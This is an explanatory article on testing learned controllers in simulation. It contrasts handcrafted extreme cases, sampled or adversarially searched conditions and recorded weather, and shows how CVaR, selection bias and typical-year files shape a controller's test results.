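# Testing learned controllers in simulation: handcrafted extreme cases and recorded real-world conditions

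## What a simulated test can say about a learned controller

A controller is a rule that turns measurements into actions. A household thermostat, for example, reads the room temperature and turns the heating on or off. In a learned controller, a computer derives the rule from data or from trial and error, instead of an engineer writing it. The rule is usually a neural network with thousands of adjustable numbers. Learned controllers can heat buildings, make robots walk, steer cars and choose the picture quality of a video stream. Engineers normally test them first in a simulator, a program that computes how the physical system would respond.

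Physical tests are slow, and their results are noisy. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, ran a learned controller and a planning controller for one month each in an occupied house in Indiana. Compared with a constant thermostat setting, the learned controller saved 20.9% of heat pump energy (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 38.3%) and the planning controller saved 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9%). Because these wide intervals overlap, two months of testing did not show which controller saves more.

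A simulator can run both controllers through the same week of weather as often as the tester likes, but the tester has to choose that weather. Test conditions are everything the simulator fixes outside the controller. They can be invented extremes or traces, which are time series recorded in the real world and replayed in the simulator. The two kinds of conditions can produce different scores and change which controller scores higher.

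### One step in a simulated building

*Sinergym* (Campoy-Nieves, Manjavacas and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source testbed for building controllers that runs on EnergyPlus, a widely used building physics program. Each simulation needs one file that describes the building and its equipment and another that holds the weather. Because the files are separate, a tester can simulate a building in a Chicago winter without changing the building file.

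Suppose the controller sets the thermostat once an hour. The simulator passes it a list of readings; in the version that Jang, Yan and colleagues (2023) used in *Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control*, there are 20, among them outdoor temperature, sunshine, indoor temperature, the number of occupants and the date. The controller returns two numbers, the temperature below which the heating starts and the temperature above which the cooling starts. EnergyPlus computes the heat flows that follow and the power that the equipment draws, and moves the clock forward. The simulator then calculates a reward for the step. Sinergym's default reward amounts to

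r = −ω · λ₁ · (power used) − (1 − ω) · λ₂ · (degrees outside the comfort range),

where ω sets how much energy matters against comfort and the two λ terms bring watts and degrees to a common scale. The reward is never positive, and the best possible controller gets as close to zero as the weather allows.

The thermostat doesn't affect the outdoor weather, which is exogenous, but it does affect the indoor temperature. A controller that lets the house cool at six o'clock has a cold house to heat at seven, so the test is closed-loop, meaning that each action changes the conditions for the next one.

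### Trial and error, or planning ahead

In reinforcement learning (RL), the computer starts with an arbitrary rule, runs it in the simulator, and adjusts the network so that actions leading to more total reward become more likely. This takes a lot of experience. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) trained heat pump controllers for a simulated house in Brussels on 1.2 million 15-minute steps, or about 34 years of operation. They then froze the networks and scored them on weeks of the year they had kept out of training.

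Model predictive control (MPC) leaves the optimization until the controller is running. In the same Brussels house, the MPC controller used a small thermal model with five temperatures, including those of the air, walls and floor. Every 15 minutes, it took new measurements, used the model and a weather forecast to compute the best heat pump settings for the next 24 hours, and applied the first of the 96 settings. MPC needs a model, and building one takes either expert time or informative historical data, as *Counter-Dyna* (2026) points out. The two approaches overlap, since some RL controllers, including the one in the Indiana house, also learn a model and plan with it.

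Published comparisons of RL and MPC differ on which is better, and Liebeskind and colleagues found one reason. Some controllers must keep the house within comfort limits, while others weigh discomfort against energy use. This choice changed energy use in their simulated house by 7 to 33%, while three algorithms that put the same heavy weight on comfort differed by at most 2%. When two controllers have different goals, a test mostly measures the effect of that difference. Their simulation also supplied exact weather forecasts, which no real house gets, and forecast errors can harm a controller that plans ahead more than most others.

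### Where the training conditions come from

An RL controller trains on a set of conditions before it is tested, and several experiments in later sections compare ways of choosing that set. One way, domain randomisation, is to draw the conditions at random from fixed ranges. To train their thermostat, Jang and colleagues shifted the average outdoor temperature, humidity, wind speed, wind direction and sunshine by random amounts, so each simulated year had a different climate.

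Unsupervised environment design (UED) replaces the random draw with a choice that depends on how the learner is doing. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes it as a game between a student, which learns the task, and a teacher, which proposes conditions. If the teacher values all conditions equally, this amounts to domain randomisation. A teacher that looks for the student's worst result tends to propose impossible tasks, so many methods aim for high regret, the gap between the student's score and the best achievable score. Computing regret requires the best possible controller, which nobody has. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found that the usual approximations track how often the student already succeeds. Their alternative favours conditions with a high p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate. This value is highest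 when the student succeeds half the time.

The same training method can produce both good and bad controllers. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, trained controllers for five simulated four-legged robots with fourteen methods, repeating each training run five times from different random starts. On one robot, a method's five controllers averaged 70% success with a standard deviation of 26 points. Another method averaged 90% with a standard deviation below one point. A single trained network's score is therefore weak evidence about the method that produced it, although it may be all the network's owner needs.

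### From one score to a summary

Write J(c, x) for the score of controller c under test condition x, with higher scores better. If the simulation contains randomness, J(c, x) is itself an average over repeated runs. A test distribution P is the set of conditions together with a weight for each, and the average score under P is

J(c, P) = Σ P(x) · J(c, x).

The average score barely reflects bad weeks that have little weight in P. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average score over only the worst part of P, such as the worst 5%. Each controller has its own worst 5%, so two controllers' CVaR scores may come from different weather.

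The invented scores below are for two thermostat controllers in five kinds of week.

| Condition | Share of the year | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild week | 40% | 92 | 86 |
| Ordinary cold week | 35% | 88 | 84 |
| Windy week | 20% | 84 | 82 |
| Heatwave | 3% | 50 | 68 |
| Cold snap | 2% | 40 | 64 |
| **Average, all five weighted equally** | | 70.8 | 76.8 |
| **Average, weighted by share of the year** | | 86.7 | 83.5 |
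| **CVaR, worst 5% of the year** | | 46.0 | 66.4 |

All of these summaries come from the same runs. A leads on the yearly average and B leads on the equal-weight average only because the weights differ. CVaR also depends on the weights, so a CVaR figure means little to a reader who does not know what P was. Over the worst 20% of the year, A scores 74.5, because most of that 20% is windy weather. Over the worst 20% of an equally weighted list, A scores 40, because that 20% is the cold snap alone.

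*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) equivalently defines CVaR as the average score under the most harmful reweighting of the conditions, within a limit. For the worst 5%, no condition's weight may grow more than twentyfold. In the table, the heatwave's weight rises from 3% to 60% and the cold snap's from 2% to 40%, which again gives A an average of 46. CVaR therefore gives some protection to a tester who has misjudged how common a condition is, but none against a condition missing from the list, because its weight is zero and multiplying it by twenty leaves it at zero.

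Using the same runs to pick the worst conditions and to score them can make the estimated CVaR too low. Suppose a controller succeeds half the time in every condition, and the tester runs each condition four times. By chance, about 6% of the conditions will show no successes and another 25% will show just one. Gilewicz and colleagues calculate that the worst quarter will then appear to have a success rate of 0.19, although those conditions are no harder than the rest. The tester can avoid this error by picking the worst conditions from one set of runs and scoring them on another. Rutherford and colleagues did this with 10,000 randomly sampled layouts in a robot navigation task. The training methods they compared did about equally well on average over all the layouts but clearly differed on the worst ones.

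Summarizing a score differently doesn't help if the score measures the wrong thing. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, recommended reporting the parts of a reward separately, which for a building means separate columns for energy and comfort. The comfort measure still has to be chosen carefully. Campoy-Nieves and colleagues found the percentage of time outside the comfort range unreliable, because a long spell slightly outside it is often better than a short, severe one.

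### Three claims that a test may support

A tester who reports that a controller scored 86.7 in simulation could mean that it will score about 86.7 in use. This is score validity, which holds when Jsim(c, P) is close to Jreal(c, P). A building owner needs it to budget for energy. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) uses made-up numbers to illustrate a way to check it for self-driving cars. Cars on the road have 17 near misses in 500 scenarios (3.4%), and simulated cars have 45 in 2,000 (2.25%). The tester wants 95% confidence that the two rates are within two percentage points of each other. The simulator fails the check even though the observed gap is only 1.15 points, because 500 road scenarios are too few to rule out a true gap of more than two points with that confidence.

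Someone choosing between two controllers needs only rank validity, which means that the better controller in the test is also the better one in use. A simulator that reads ten points too high for every controller has perfect rank validity but poor score validity. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reported something close to this when it compared simulated and physical robots on tasks such as packing a toy. For some controllers, the simulated success rates differed from the physical ones, but both followed the same trend during training. Each rate came from only 16 to 27 runs. At 20 runs and 50% success, the standard error is 11 points, so the data could confirm only large differences between controllers. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) appropriately limits its conclusion to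 cases where one controller *substantially* outperforms another in the simulator.

Score validity does not guarantee rank validity either. A simulator that is accurate to within three points for every controller can easily misorder two whose real scores are one point apart. Such a mistake matters more when the real gap is larger, so some checks use MMRV, which weights ranking errors by that gap.

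The remaining claim, that the test has found a failure that can occur, requires no weights. It requires only that the condition is possible and that the physical system would fail in it too. Engineers call the search for such cases falsification, and *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes it from finding the most likely failure and from estimating the probability of failure. Because the search seeks out failures, crashing a simulated car in 300 of 1,000 attempts does not imply a 30% crash rate on the road. The search may also miss failures. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that such searches tend to converge on a single failure and leave the others unexplored. A condition in which every controller would fail reveals nothing about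 the one being tested, which is why Rutherford and colleagues dropped layouts with no route to the goal.

A simulated test can be accurate for one claim about a controller and inaccurate for another. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared five robot controllers on nine tabletop tasks, in simulators and on a physical robot arm. One simulator, VLA-Arena, ranked the controllers in the same order as the physical tests when the wording of the instructions changed, but its ranking had zero rank correlation with the physical one when lighting and image quality changed. Moving the objects around reduced performance most in VLA-Arena, whereas unfamiliar objects reduced it most on the physical robot. The physical tests had only five runs per controller, task and type of change, so the exact correlations are not very reliable. Still, a developer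 who used VLA-Arena to decide what to fix next would probably have chosen the wrong weakness.

### Wrong weather and wrong walls

A simulated score can differ from the real one because the test conditions don't represent what the controller meets in use, or because the model of the system is wrong. A thermostat, for example, might be tested with unrepresentative weather or with an inaccurate model of the building's physics. In the simulation literature, *Uncertainty Quantification using Simulation Output* (2023) uses "input uncertainty" for the effect of errors in the distributions fed into a simulation, and *An Uncertainty Quantification Method for Inexact Simulation Models* (2017) uses "model discrepancy" for the difference between the model and reality.

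Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, separate the two with a line of algebra. They work on epidemic projections, but the algebra carries over. Let x be the condition in the test and x* the condition that actually arrived. Then

Jsim(c, x) − Jreal(c, x*) = [Jsim(c, x) − Jreal(c, x)] + [Jreal(c, x) − Jreal(c, x*)].

The left side is the gap a tester sees. The first bracket is model error, the difference between the simulator and the physical system under the same conditions. The second is condition error, the difference between the physical system under the tested conditions and under the real ones. The two errors can have opposite signs and offset each other.

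In this invented example, the score is January energy use. The simulated January is too mild and the simulated walls are too thin, and the simulator gives 1,000 kWh. The physical house would have used 850 kWh in that mild month, so the model error is +150 kWh. In the colder January that arrived, the house used 1,010 kWh, so the condition error is −160 kWh. The two errors nearly cancel, and the simulator looks accurate because its result is only 10 kWh off. Replaying the recorded weather removes the condition error, but the thin walls leak more heat in the cold. The simulator now gives 1,190 kWh, and the whole 180 kWh excess is model error.

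Recorded conditions don't correct any other part of the simulation. To correct the simulated walls, the tester needs measurements of how the building's temperature responded to known weather and heating. Liebeskind and colleagues used this method for the small model inside their MPC controller. They fitted it to two weeks of the house's operation and checked it on the following two, where its temperature predictions had a root-mean-square error of 0.25 °C. Their house was itself a simulation, so the check shows how well the small model matches the large one, not how well either would match a real house in Brussels.

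A tester can also change the simulator and keep the weather the same. Jang and colleagues trained their controllers in a simulator with one-hour time steps, then tested them in one with 15-minute steps, under the same six weather patterns. Average reward fell by 8.5% for ordinary RL, about 7% for domain randomisation and 3.1% for their own UED method, which searches for weather where the controller is most uncertain. They treat the finer simulator as a stand-in for the real world, but the change is mild because both versions use the same building model and equations. A physical building would differ in ways that no change of time step can reproduce.

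Two independently built simulators can disagree about whether a system is safe in the same scenario. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) tested a driver-assistance system in two commercial driving simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. Searches for critical scenarios found 229 safety violations in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC, but scenarios from one simulator often produced a different verdict when re-run in the other. Because the scenario settings were the same, the disagreement came from the simulators' models, and recording more traffic would not have shown which simulator was right.

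## Designing extreme test cases by hand

A condition missing from a test set cannot affect the score. Recorded data often lack the conditions that worry an owner most, so testers handcraft extreme cases, such as a week of severe cold, an icy road or a cluttered room. A handcrafted case is informative only if it could happen and a good controller could cope with it.

A tester can build a set of such cases in seven steps, shown here for a thermostat.

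1. List the ways the system can fail, with a measurement that would reveal each one. A bedroom may be too cold when the occupants wake up, or a sunny room may overheat in the afternoon. Indoor temperature reveals both.
2. Choose the parameters that cause those failures. A cold bedroom depends on the outdoor temperature, the wind and the hour at which people get up. It helps to add a parameter that should make no difference. If it does make one, something is wrong with the test set-up.
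3. Take the bounds from records, such as the lowest temperature at the nearest weather station in 50 years. Wider bounds need a stated reason. Jang and colleagues set their upper limit for outdoor temperature at 60.7 °C, four degrees above the highest air temperature ever recorded on Earth.
4. Keep the combinations physically possible. Phoenix has had afternoons at 45 °C and hours at 100% humidity, but never both at once.
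5. Check that some controller can succeed. If the bedroom stays cold with the heating at full power all week, the case tests the heat pump rather than the controller.
6. Vary the severity in steps. A single test at −20 °C shows only whether the controller copes, while tests at −5, −10, −15 and −20 °C show where it starts to fail. Parameters can also interact, so some tests should change several at once.
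7. Fix the cases, their weights and the pass mark before training starts. A developer who keeps whichever version of a controller does best on the extreme cases has in effect trained on them.

### Five invented climates for one building

Jang and colleagues tested their thermostat controllers in a simulated one-storey building of 464 m². The base weather came from hourly recordings in Arizona. They added five extreme conditions of their own: a hot and dry drought, a wet and windy storm, a humid heatwave, a cold snap and erratic weather. None appeared in training.

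Each invented condition is the Arizona weather plus an offset for each of five variables: temperature, humidity, wind speed, wind direction and sunshine. The offset x wanders around an average value μ. From one time step to the next, it changes according to

x_next = x − (Δt/τ)(x − μ) + σ · √(2/τ) · Z,

where Δt is the length of the step, Z is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, σ sets the size of the random changes and τ sets how slowly the offset returns to its average. Jang and colleagues estimated σ and τ from the recording and changed only μ. A temperature μ of +8, for instance, makes the weather 8 °C warmer on average. They don't give the values of μ for their five conditions, so a reader of the paper can't compare the cold snap with the coldest weather on record in Arizona. It is also hard to see how new averages alone could make weather erratic, because σ and τ control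 how much it varies.

Their training method, ActivePLR, searches for its own training weather. Part of the controller's network predicts future reward. ActivePLR repeats this prediction with random pieces of the network switched off and uses the variance of the answers as a measure of uncertainty, U. It then adjusts the five averages in small steps to increase

U(μ) − γ · (distance between μ and the base weather).

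The search therefore favours weather where the predictions disagree, and γ controls how close it stays to Arizona's weather. ActivePLR saves the conditions it finds and replays those where the reward predictions were least accurate.

All rewards in this set-up are penalties. On the base weather, ActivePLR's penalty was 9% smaller than that of plain reinforcement learning and 24% smaller than that of a thermostat with fixed rules. If the thermostat's penalty is 100, the reported percentages imply penalties of 91 for domain randomisation, about 84 for plain reinforcement learning and 76 for ActivePLR.

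ActivePLR outperformed plain reinforcement learning by only 3% on average across all six conditions. If penalties were at least as large in the extreme conditions as in the base weather, its lead across the five extremes alone was between 1.8% and 3%. ActivePLR was designed for robustness to extreme weather, but it gained more in ordinary weather than in the extremes. It still beat every baseline significantly in three of the five extremes, and it reduced uncomfortable days across the six conditions by 15%.

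Domain randomisation did worse than plain reinforcement learning on the base weather and only about as well as the fixed rules on the five extremes. Jang and colleagues suspect that random draws produced weather too unrealistic to learn from. Another of their experiments supports this. A larger γ, which keeps training weather closer to Arizona's, helped in both ordinary and extreme weather, although they had expected it to hurt in the extremes. They ran this experiment on the same six conditions they used to compare methods, so choosing γ by its result would break the seventh rule above.

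The 3% average weights the six conditions equally, as if the building had ordinary weather for two months of the year and extreme weather for the other ten. Weighting each condition by how often it occurs would probably give an average much closer to 9%.

The constant shifts also change what the test measures. Each simulated run in training lasted 8,760 hours, or one year, so a "cold snap" made by shifting the average temperature over such a run makes the whole year colder. A real cold snap may last three days and begin while the walls are still warm, so a good controller can heat the house in advance. A permanently cold year does not test this skill, but lowering the temperature for a few days within an otherwise normal winter would.

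All six conditions also start from one site's weather. Jang and colleagues acknowledged that their handcrafted cases might be unrealistic and ran another test based on 120 weather files from across the US. A variant of their method that does not replay saved conditions beat every baseline on all 120, with a median lead of 5% over plain reinforcement learning. Domain randomisation again did worse than plain reinforcement learning. This test is better evidence than the five invented climates, but the researchers reduced each variable in each file to three numbers (μ, σ and τ) and used these to add noise to the Arizona recording, rather than replaying the files themselves. Noise with a constant average cannot reproduce seasonal differences between sites, such as Minnesota's weather differing from Arizona's far more in winter than in summer.

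Jang and colleagues used the simulator with the finer time step as a stand-in for reality. There, the variant without replay lost 6.1% of its reward, about twice ActivePLR's loss, although the two had performed about equally on the original six conditions. The researchers could only guess why. The fixed-rule thermostat lost almost nothing, so the change reveals how closely a learned controller depends on the simulator's timing.

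### Sampling the cases instead of choosing them

Rutherford and colleagues object to hand-designed test cases in general. They argue that such cases are arbitrary, so a controller's performance on them is weak evidence of how it will perform elsewhere. Many training methods are also supposed to make a controller robust to the worst conditions it could meet, and a short list of chosen cases can't test this.

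They replace the list with a program that generates random cases. In their main experiment, a simulated robot drives across an 11-by-11-metre map with randomly placed walls. The test has four steps:

1. Generate 10,000 random layouts in which the robot can reach the goal.
2. Run the controller ten times on each layout.
3. Find the layouts with the lowest success rates, for example the worst 1%.
4. Run the controller on those layouts again and report the average success rate of the new runs.

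The result is the CVaR of the success rate. Papers label it in opposite ways. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) writes 0.9 for an average over the worst tenth, and notes that other work writes 0.1. A tester could also report only the worst case, but that number can depend on one unusual run. *RCSP* (2026) similarly notes that robots that plan their own route may brake or take long detours, even when most outcomes are safe, if they judge each option by its worst simulated outcome.

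The training methods that Rutherford and colleagues compared performed similarly at 100%, which is the plain average over all the layouts. Their own method did better over a wide range of smaller percentages, where only an idealised method trained exclusively on layouts known to be solvable matched it.

The same two methods also led on their hand-designed layouts for the driving robot. In Minigrid, a simpler maze task, most methods scored about the same on the hand-designed mazes but differed clearly on the worst random ones. The hand-designed set did not clearly favour a different method in any of the three settings where they used both kinds of layout. This supports the complaint that a short list can miss differences, but it is weaker evidence that such a list picks the wrong controller.

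Sampling also requires someone to decide how large the map is, how many walls it has and how the generator places them. When Rutherford and colleagues repeated their Minigrid test with at most 30 walls instead of 60, the methods performed very similarly. With the driving robot, their method still led after they halved the maximum share of wall cells. The result on the worst 1% of random mazes depends on the generator's settings, just as an average over five chosen climates depends on which climates are chosen, and neither figure measures how often a robot in a real warehouse would fail.

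Random sampling can also miss rare structures. If one layout in 10,000 contains a particular kind of trap, a random sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing no such layout. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks where a small subset of the settings requires a much more complex controller. A designer who knows about a rare trap can add it to the test.

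A test case with several robots can be unsolvable even if each robot has a path to its own goal. Rutherford and colleagues checked for such paths in their tests with four robots. Two robots that must pass each other in a narrow corridor could satisfy this check and still be unable to both reach their goals.

### Why the worst cases need a second run

The fourth step of their test corrects the selection bias described earlier. When a controller with a true success rate of 0.5 everywhere gets four runs per layout, its worst quarter consists of layouts with no successes (6.25% of the total) and layouts with one (18.75%). The apparent success rate of that quarter is

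(0.0625 × 0 + 0.1875 × 0.25) / 0.25 = 0.1875,

or about 0.19. The tester chose these layouts because the controller was unlucky on them, then counted the same bad luck as part of the score. New runs on the chosen layouts have no such selection, so they average 0.5 again.

More runs reduce the bias but do not remove it. With ten runs per layout, the worst quarter of layouts appears to have a success rate of 0.30, and the worst 1% a rate of 0.09, so the bias is greatest for the small percentages that matter most in a safety test.

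Using the same runs to choose and score the layouts can also reverse a ranking. Another controller might always fail on 15% of the layouts and always succeed on the rest. Its success rate over its worst quarter would be 0.4, with no variation due to chance. The controller with a true rate of 0.5 everywhere is better by this measure, but a tester who uses the same ten runs for both steps will score it at 0.30 and rank it lower.

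A second pass over the chosen layouts has a smaller error in the opposite direction, because the chosen layouts are not exactly the hardest ones. Suppose the controller always fails on 1% of layouts and succeeds half the time on the rest. With four runs per layout in the first pass, about six times as many ordinary layouts as certain failures will show no successes. If the tester picks the worst 1% and breaks ties at random, the second pass will give a success rate of about 0.43, when the true rate on the hardest 1% is zero. With ten runs per layout in the first pass, it will give 0.04. The first pass therefore needs enough runs to identify the hard layouts, even though its scores are not used in the result.

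### Letting a program search for failures

An automatic search tries a condition, measures how badly the controller does, and uses the result to choose the next condition, whereas both methods described so far choose conditions without looking at the controller. Two systems from May 2026 use this kind of search to test congestion controllers, the software rules that decide how fast a computer sends data over a network.

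*AdvNet* (Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues, 2026) searched for bandwidth and latency patterns that hurt 17 controllers in Linux. The user sets bounds, here 1 to 100 megabits per second for bandwidth and 5 to 100 milliseconds for latency. A genetic algorithm then combines and randomly changes the most damaging patterns it has found so far.

A search for low scores alone would simply cut the connection. AdvNet therefore compares the controller with a reference, often another controller on the same network pattern:

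damage = (reference score − controller score) / (larger of the two).

If the reference sends 80 Mbps and the controller sends 20, the damage is 0.75. A real program achieved the reference score, so a better result is possible in this case. Someone testing a building's temperature controller could use a second thermostat as the reference.

Ahmed and colleagues observed the selection bias described in the previous section. When they re-tested the patterns that had caused the most damage, the average damage was significantly lower. They now use the last tenth of the search time to re-test the best 25 candidates, dropping half in each round until five or fewer remain. They then test the winner once more and report the score from that test.

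AdvNet's search found damaging patterns in 448 of 544 comparisons between pairs of controllers. One pattern exposed a fault in Linux. It kept latency high for about a second and then suddenly lowered it, so later packets overtook earlier ones. With the controller BBR, this made the receiving computer mishandle a packet and forced the sender to stop and wait. A person might have tested high and low latency without testing the drop between them. People still had to find the cause, because AdvNet doesn't explain the patterns it produces. Ahmed and colleagues regard such searches as a complement to realistic tests.

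In *CCLab*, Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning for the search and included two learned controllers, Orca and Canopy, in their tests. At first, the search could choose any bandwidth between 1 and 96 Mbps at each step. It jumped between the extremes, which hurt the controllers' performance but taught the researchers little. They then limited the average change per step to 48 Mbps over a short window. This limit still allows a jump from 1 to 96 Mbps if the bandwidth stays the same at the next step, because the average change is then 47.5 Mbps.

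They searched for a damaging pattern for each of six controllers, then tested every controller on all six patterns. The table shows the percentage of the available bandwidth each controller used.

| Controller | Random patterns | Pattern found for this controller | Worst of the six patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy (learned) | 89.7 | 82.7 | 82.7 |
| Orca (learned) | 95.6 | 85.5 | 83.5 |
| Vegas | 65.2 | 48.4 | 48.4 |
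| Illinois | 98.7 | 83.6 | 80.3 |
| Cubic | 94.5 | 86.8 | 75.7 |
| LP | 85.6 | 75.4 | 56.0 |

On their worst patterns, the learned controllers lost 7 and 12 percentage points and the hand-designed ones lost 17 to 30. Chen and colleagues conclude that the learned controllers are more robust. The third column makes this less certain, because on the patterns found specifically for them, Cubic lost about 8 points and LP about 10, similar to the learned controllers. The search for LP's weakness stopped at 75.4%, but a pattern found for Canopy reduced LP to 56.0%. A controller may therefore look robust because the search missed its worst case. Running every controller on every pattern, as Chen and colleagues did, takes little extra work and detects some of these misses.

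The bandwidth limits came from the data used to train learned controllers, so the test did not expose Orca and Canopy to bandwidths outside their training range. LP is also a special case because its designers meant it to give way to other traffic.

Scores on a damaging pattern can overstate a controller's improvement if the same pattern guided its training. Chen and colleagues retrained Orca with damaging patterns making up a fifth of its training, and its bandwidth use on the damaging pattern rose from 85.5% to 91.7%. They chose that proportion after trying several and looking at the scores on the same pattern, so the gain on a new pattern may be smaller. When Orca was trained only on damaging patterns, it used 34% of the bandwidth on random patterns instead of 96%.

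### Working from failure modes to a grid

A grid of conditions takes more runs than a short list of cases, but it shows both where a controller works and where it fails. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, built such a grid for a controller that performs a J-turn, in which a car drives backwards, spins through 180° and continues forwards. Developers had tuned the controller on dry asphalt from a single starting state, and it succeeded 90.11% of the time under those conditions.

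The test designers began with four physical failures: turning too little or too far, losing tyre grip, spinning out of control and rolling too much. For each one, they asked which measurement would reveal it, which wrong control decision would cause it and which condition would make that decision more likely. Loss of grip, for example, shows up as high sideways acceleration. It happens when the controller steers harder than the friction allows, so they made weather a test parameter.

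The full grid had 1,152 trials, combining four kinds of weather, four waiting times before the stunt, four reverse speeds, three angles at which the controller starts to straighten the car, day or night, and three lengths of recording afterwards. A trial passed if the car turned 180°, give or take 10°, and had stopped spinning and sliding by the end of the manoeuvre. Only 195 trials (16.9%) passed.

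The fall from 90% to 17% overstates how badly the controller performs in new conditions. The reverse speed and the straightening angle are controller settings, so the grid tests twelve versions of the controller. Six of them failed every trial, and the best passed 56.2%. Every trial with a half-second wait also failed, probably because the simulator had just placed the car on the road and its suspension was still settling. A real car would not start like that. Leaving those trials out raises the overall pass rate considerably.

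| Trials included | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 16.9% |
| All except those with a half-second wait | 22.6% |
| Best controller settings only | 56.2% |
| Best controller settings, without the half-second wait | 75.0% |

The grid was still useful because it showed how the settings interact. At a reverse speed of 10 metres per second, the controller worked to some extent with all three straightening angles, but at 6 metres per second it worked only with the smallest. Varying one setting at a time could have missed this. Switching between day and night or changing the length of the recording made almost no difference, as Chandra Shekar and colleagues had expected, which is some reassurance about the set-up.

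The pass rate was 4.9% in fog and 22.6% in rain, even though the simulated road was more slippery in rain. In the fog trials, however, the car was already rolling when the stunt began, so it is unclear whether fog or the rolling start caused the failures. Because a label such as "fog" can hide differences like this, testers should check that each case differs from the others only in the intended way.

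The pass mark matters as much as the conditions. The test software used a looser score that accepted errors of up to 25° and kept measuring after the manoeuvre had ended. By that score, the best of the twelve pairs of settings had a 54.2% success rate. The same pair never passed the stricter test, because the car typically stopped turning at 158° and drifted the rest of the way later.

Grids grow quickly as parameters are added, so Chandra Shekar and colleagues also tried a search that needs fewer trials. It tests the corners of the grid first, then looks for the boundary between passes and failures and follows it. It found 181 of the 195 passes in 631 trials instead of 1,152. It missed two small groups of passes at high reverse speeds because none of its early trials landed there.

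The researchers ran two J-turns with a real car in a car park, and both passed the 180° check. For safety, they chose a low speed at which the simulator predicted the turn could succeed. The two trials therefore did not test whether the real car would fail in the conditions where the simulated one did.

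## Building a test set from recorded conditions

A weather record of a cold week includes the wind, cloud and humidity that occurred with the cold, whereas the designer of an extreme case has to guess them. But a record covers one place and one period, and turning it into a test takes many decisions. The tester defines where and when the controller will work, obtains matching records, cleans them, splits them between training and testing, cuts them into episodes, groups the episodes by severity and weights each group.

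Building control is a convenient example because the controller's actions do not affect the weather. *Counter-Dyna* therefore takes the weather and electricity prices from recorded data during training, and its learned model predicts only the indoor temperature and the reward.

### Typical years and actual years

A description such as "a heat pump controller for houses in Brussels over the next ten winters" is specific enough to determine which records are relevant. Temperatures measured at an airport outside the city may be lower at night than those in the city, and temperatures from the 1970s may be lower overall than those of the next ten winters.

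Many building simulations use a typical meteorological year (TMY) instead of an actual one. The National Climatic Center (1981) described the aim as 8,760 hourly observations, containing real weather sequences, that represent a place's long-term average conditions. The file joins twelve recorded months, which can come from twelve different years. In the version called TMY3, the choice of a January works like this:

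1. For each January on record, compare the distribution of daily figures, such as mean temperature, with their distribution over all Januaries together. Add up the differences, using a fixed weight for each figure.
2. Put the five Januaries with the smallest totals on a shortlist.
3. Choose one whose means and medians are close to the long-term values and which has no unusually long run of extreme days.

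The first step excludes unusual Januaries and the last excludes long cold spells. Joining months from different years also removes winters with several cold months in a row. NREL, the US laboratory that produces the files, warned in the manual for an earlier version that the files are not suitable for designing systems to handle worst-case conditions. NREL gave the same warning in *News Release NR-1208*, which announced TMY3 files for 1,020 US locations.

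Even the choice of a typical month is uncertain. Lyu and Zhou (2026), in *Simultaneous Inference for Centre-Outward Rankings of Random Objects*, asked whether 40 to 50 years of records are enough to identify the most typical one. They treated each calendar month at each of 40 US weather stations separately, which gave 433 combinations with enough data. They call a January central if a randomly drawn January tends to be more similar to it than to another random January. For each combination, they computed a set of years that contains the most central one with 95% confidence.

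At Olympia Airport in Washington State, nine of 49 Januaries remained in the set. The TMY3 procedure ranks 2004 first, while Lyu and Zhou estimate that 2002 was the most central. Heating degree days, the sum of how far each day's temperature falls below a base temperature, largely determine how much energy heating takes. The choice among the nine Januaries changes them by up to 15% of their average. Across all the combinations, the median set had eight members, and their heating or cooling degree days typically spanned 20% of the monthly average.

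The uncertainty for a whole year is probably smaller, because choosing a cold example of one month can offset choosing a mild example of another. Lyu and Zhou also compared months on temperature, humidity and wind but not on sunshine, which matters for a house with large windows. They recommend applying the usual TMY3 checks to every year in the set and reporting the range of simulated energy use. The same runs would help someone choosing between two controllers, because if one performs better in all nine Januaries, the choice doesn't depend on which January is most typical.

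A set of nine near-typical Januaries still leaves out the severe ones. Wang and Kimbrough (2025) note in *Resampling Methods that Generate Time Series Data* that a building may last more than 50 years and will meet a wider range of weather than a typical year contains. Testing on actual years adds back the cold spells and cold winters, and shows how much a controller's score varies from year to year.

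Computing time is one reason to use less than the full record. The MPC controller that Liebeskind and colleagues tested took about four seconds to choose each 15-minute setting. A year has 35,040 such steps, so choosing the settings for one year would take about 39 hours on one processor core, and for 20 recorded years more than a month. Their learned controllers took 22 microseconds per step and could choose settings for all 20 years in about 15 seconds, not counting the time to simulate the building.

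### Cleaning without deleting the extremes

Faulty readings and real extremes can look alike. If a year of temperature readings had no faults and followed a normal distribution, a rule that deletes readings more than three standard deviations from the average would still remove about 24 hours, including the 12 coldest. Wang and Kimbrough describe the usual practice of sizing heating equipment for a temperature lower than 99.6% of the year's readings, which leaves 35 colder hours. The rule would delete the coldest third of those hours.

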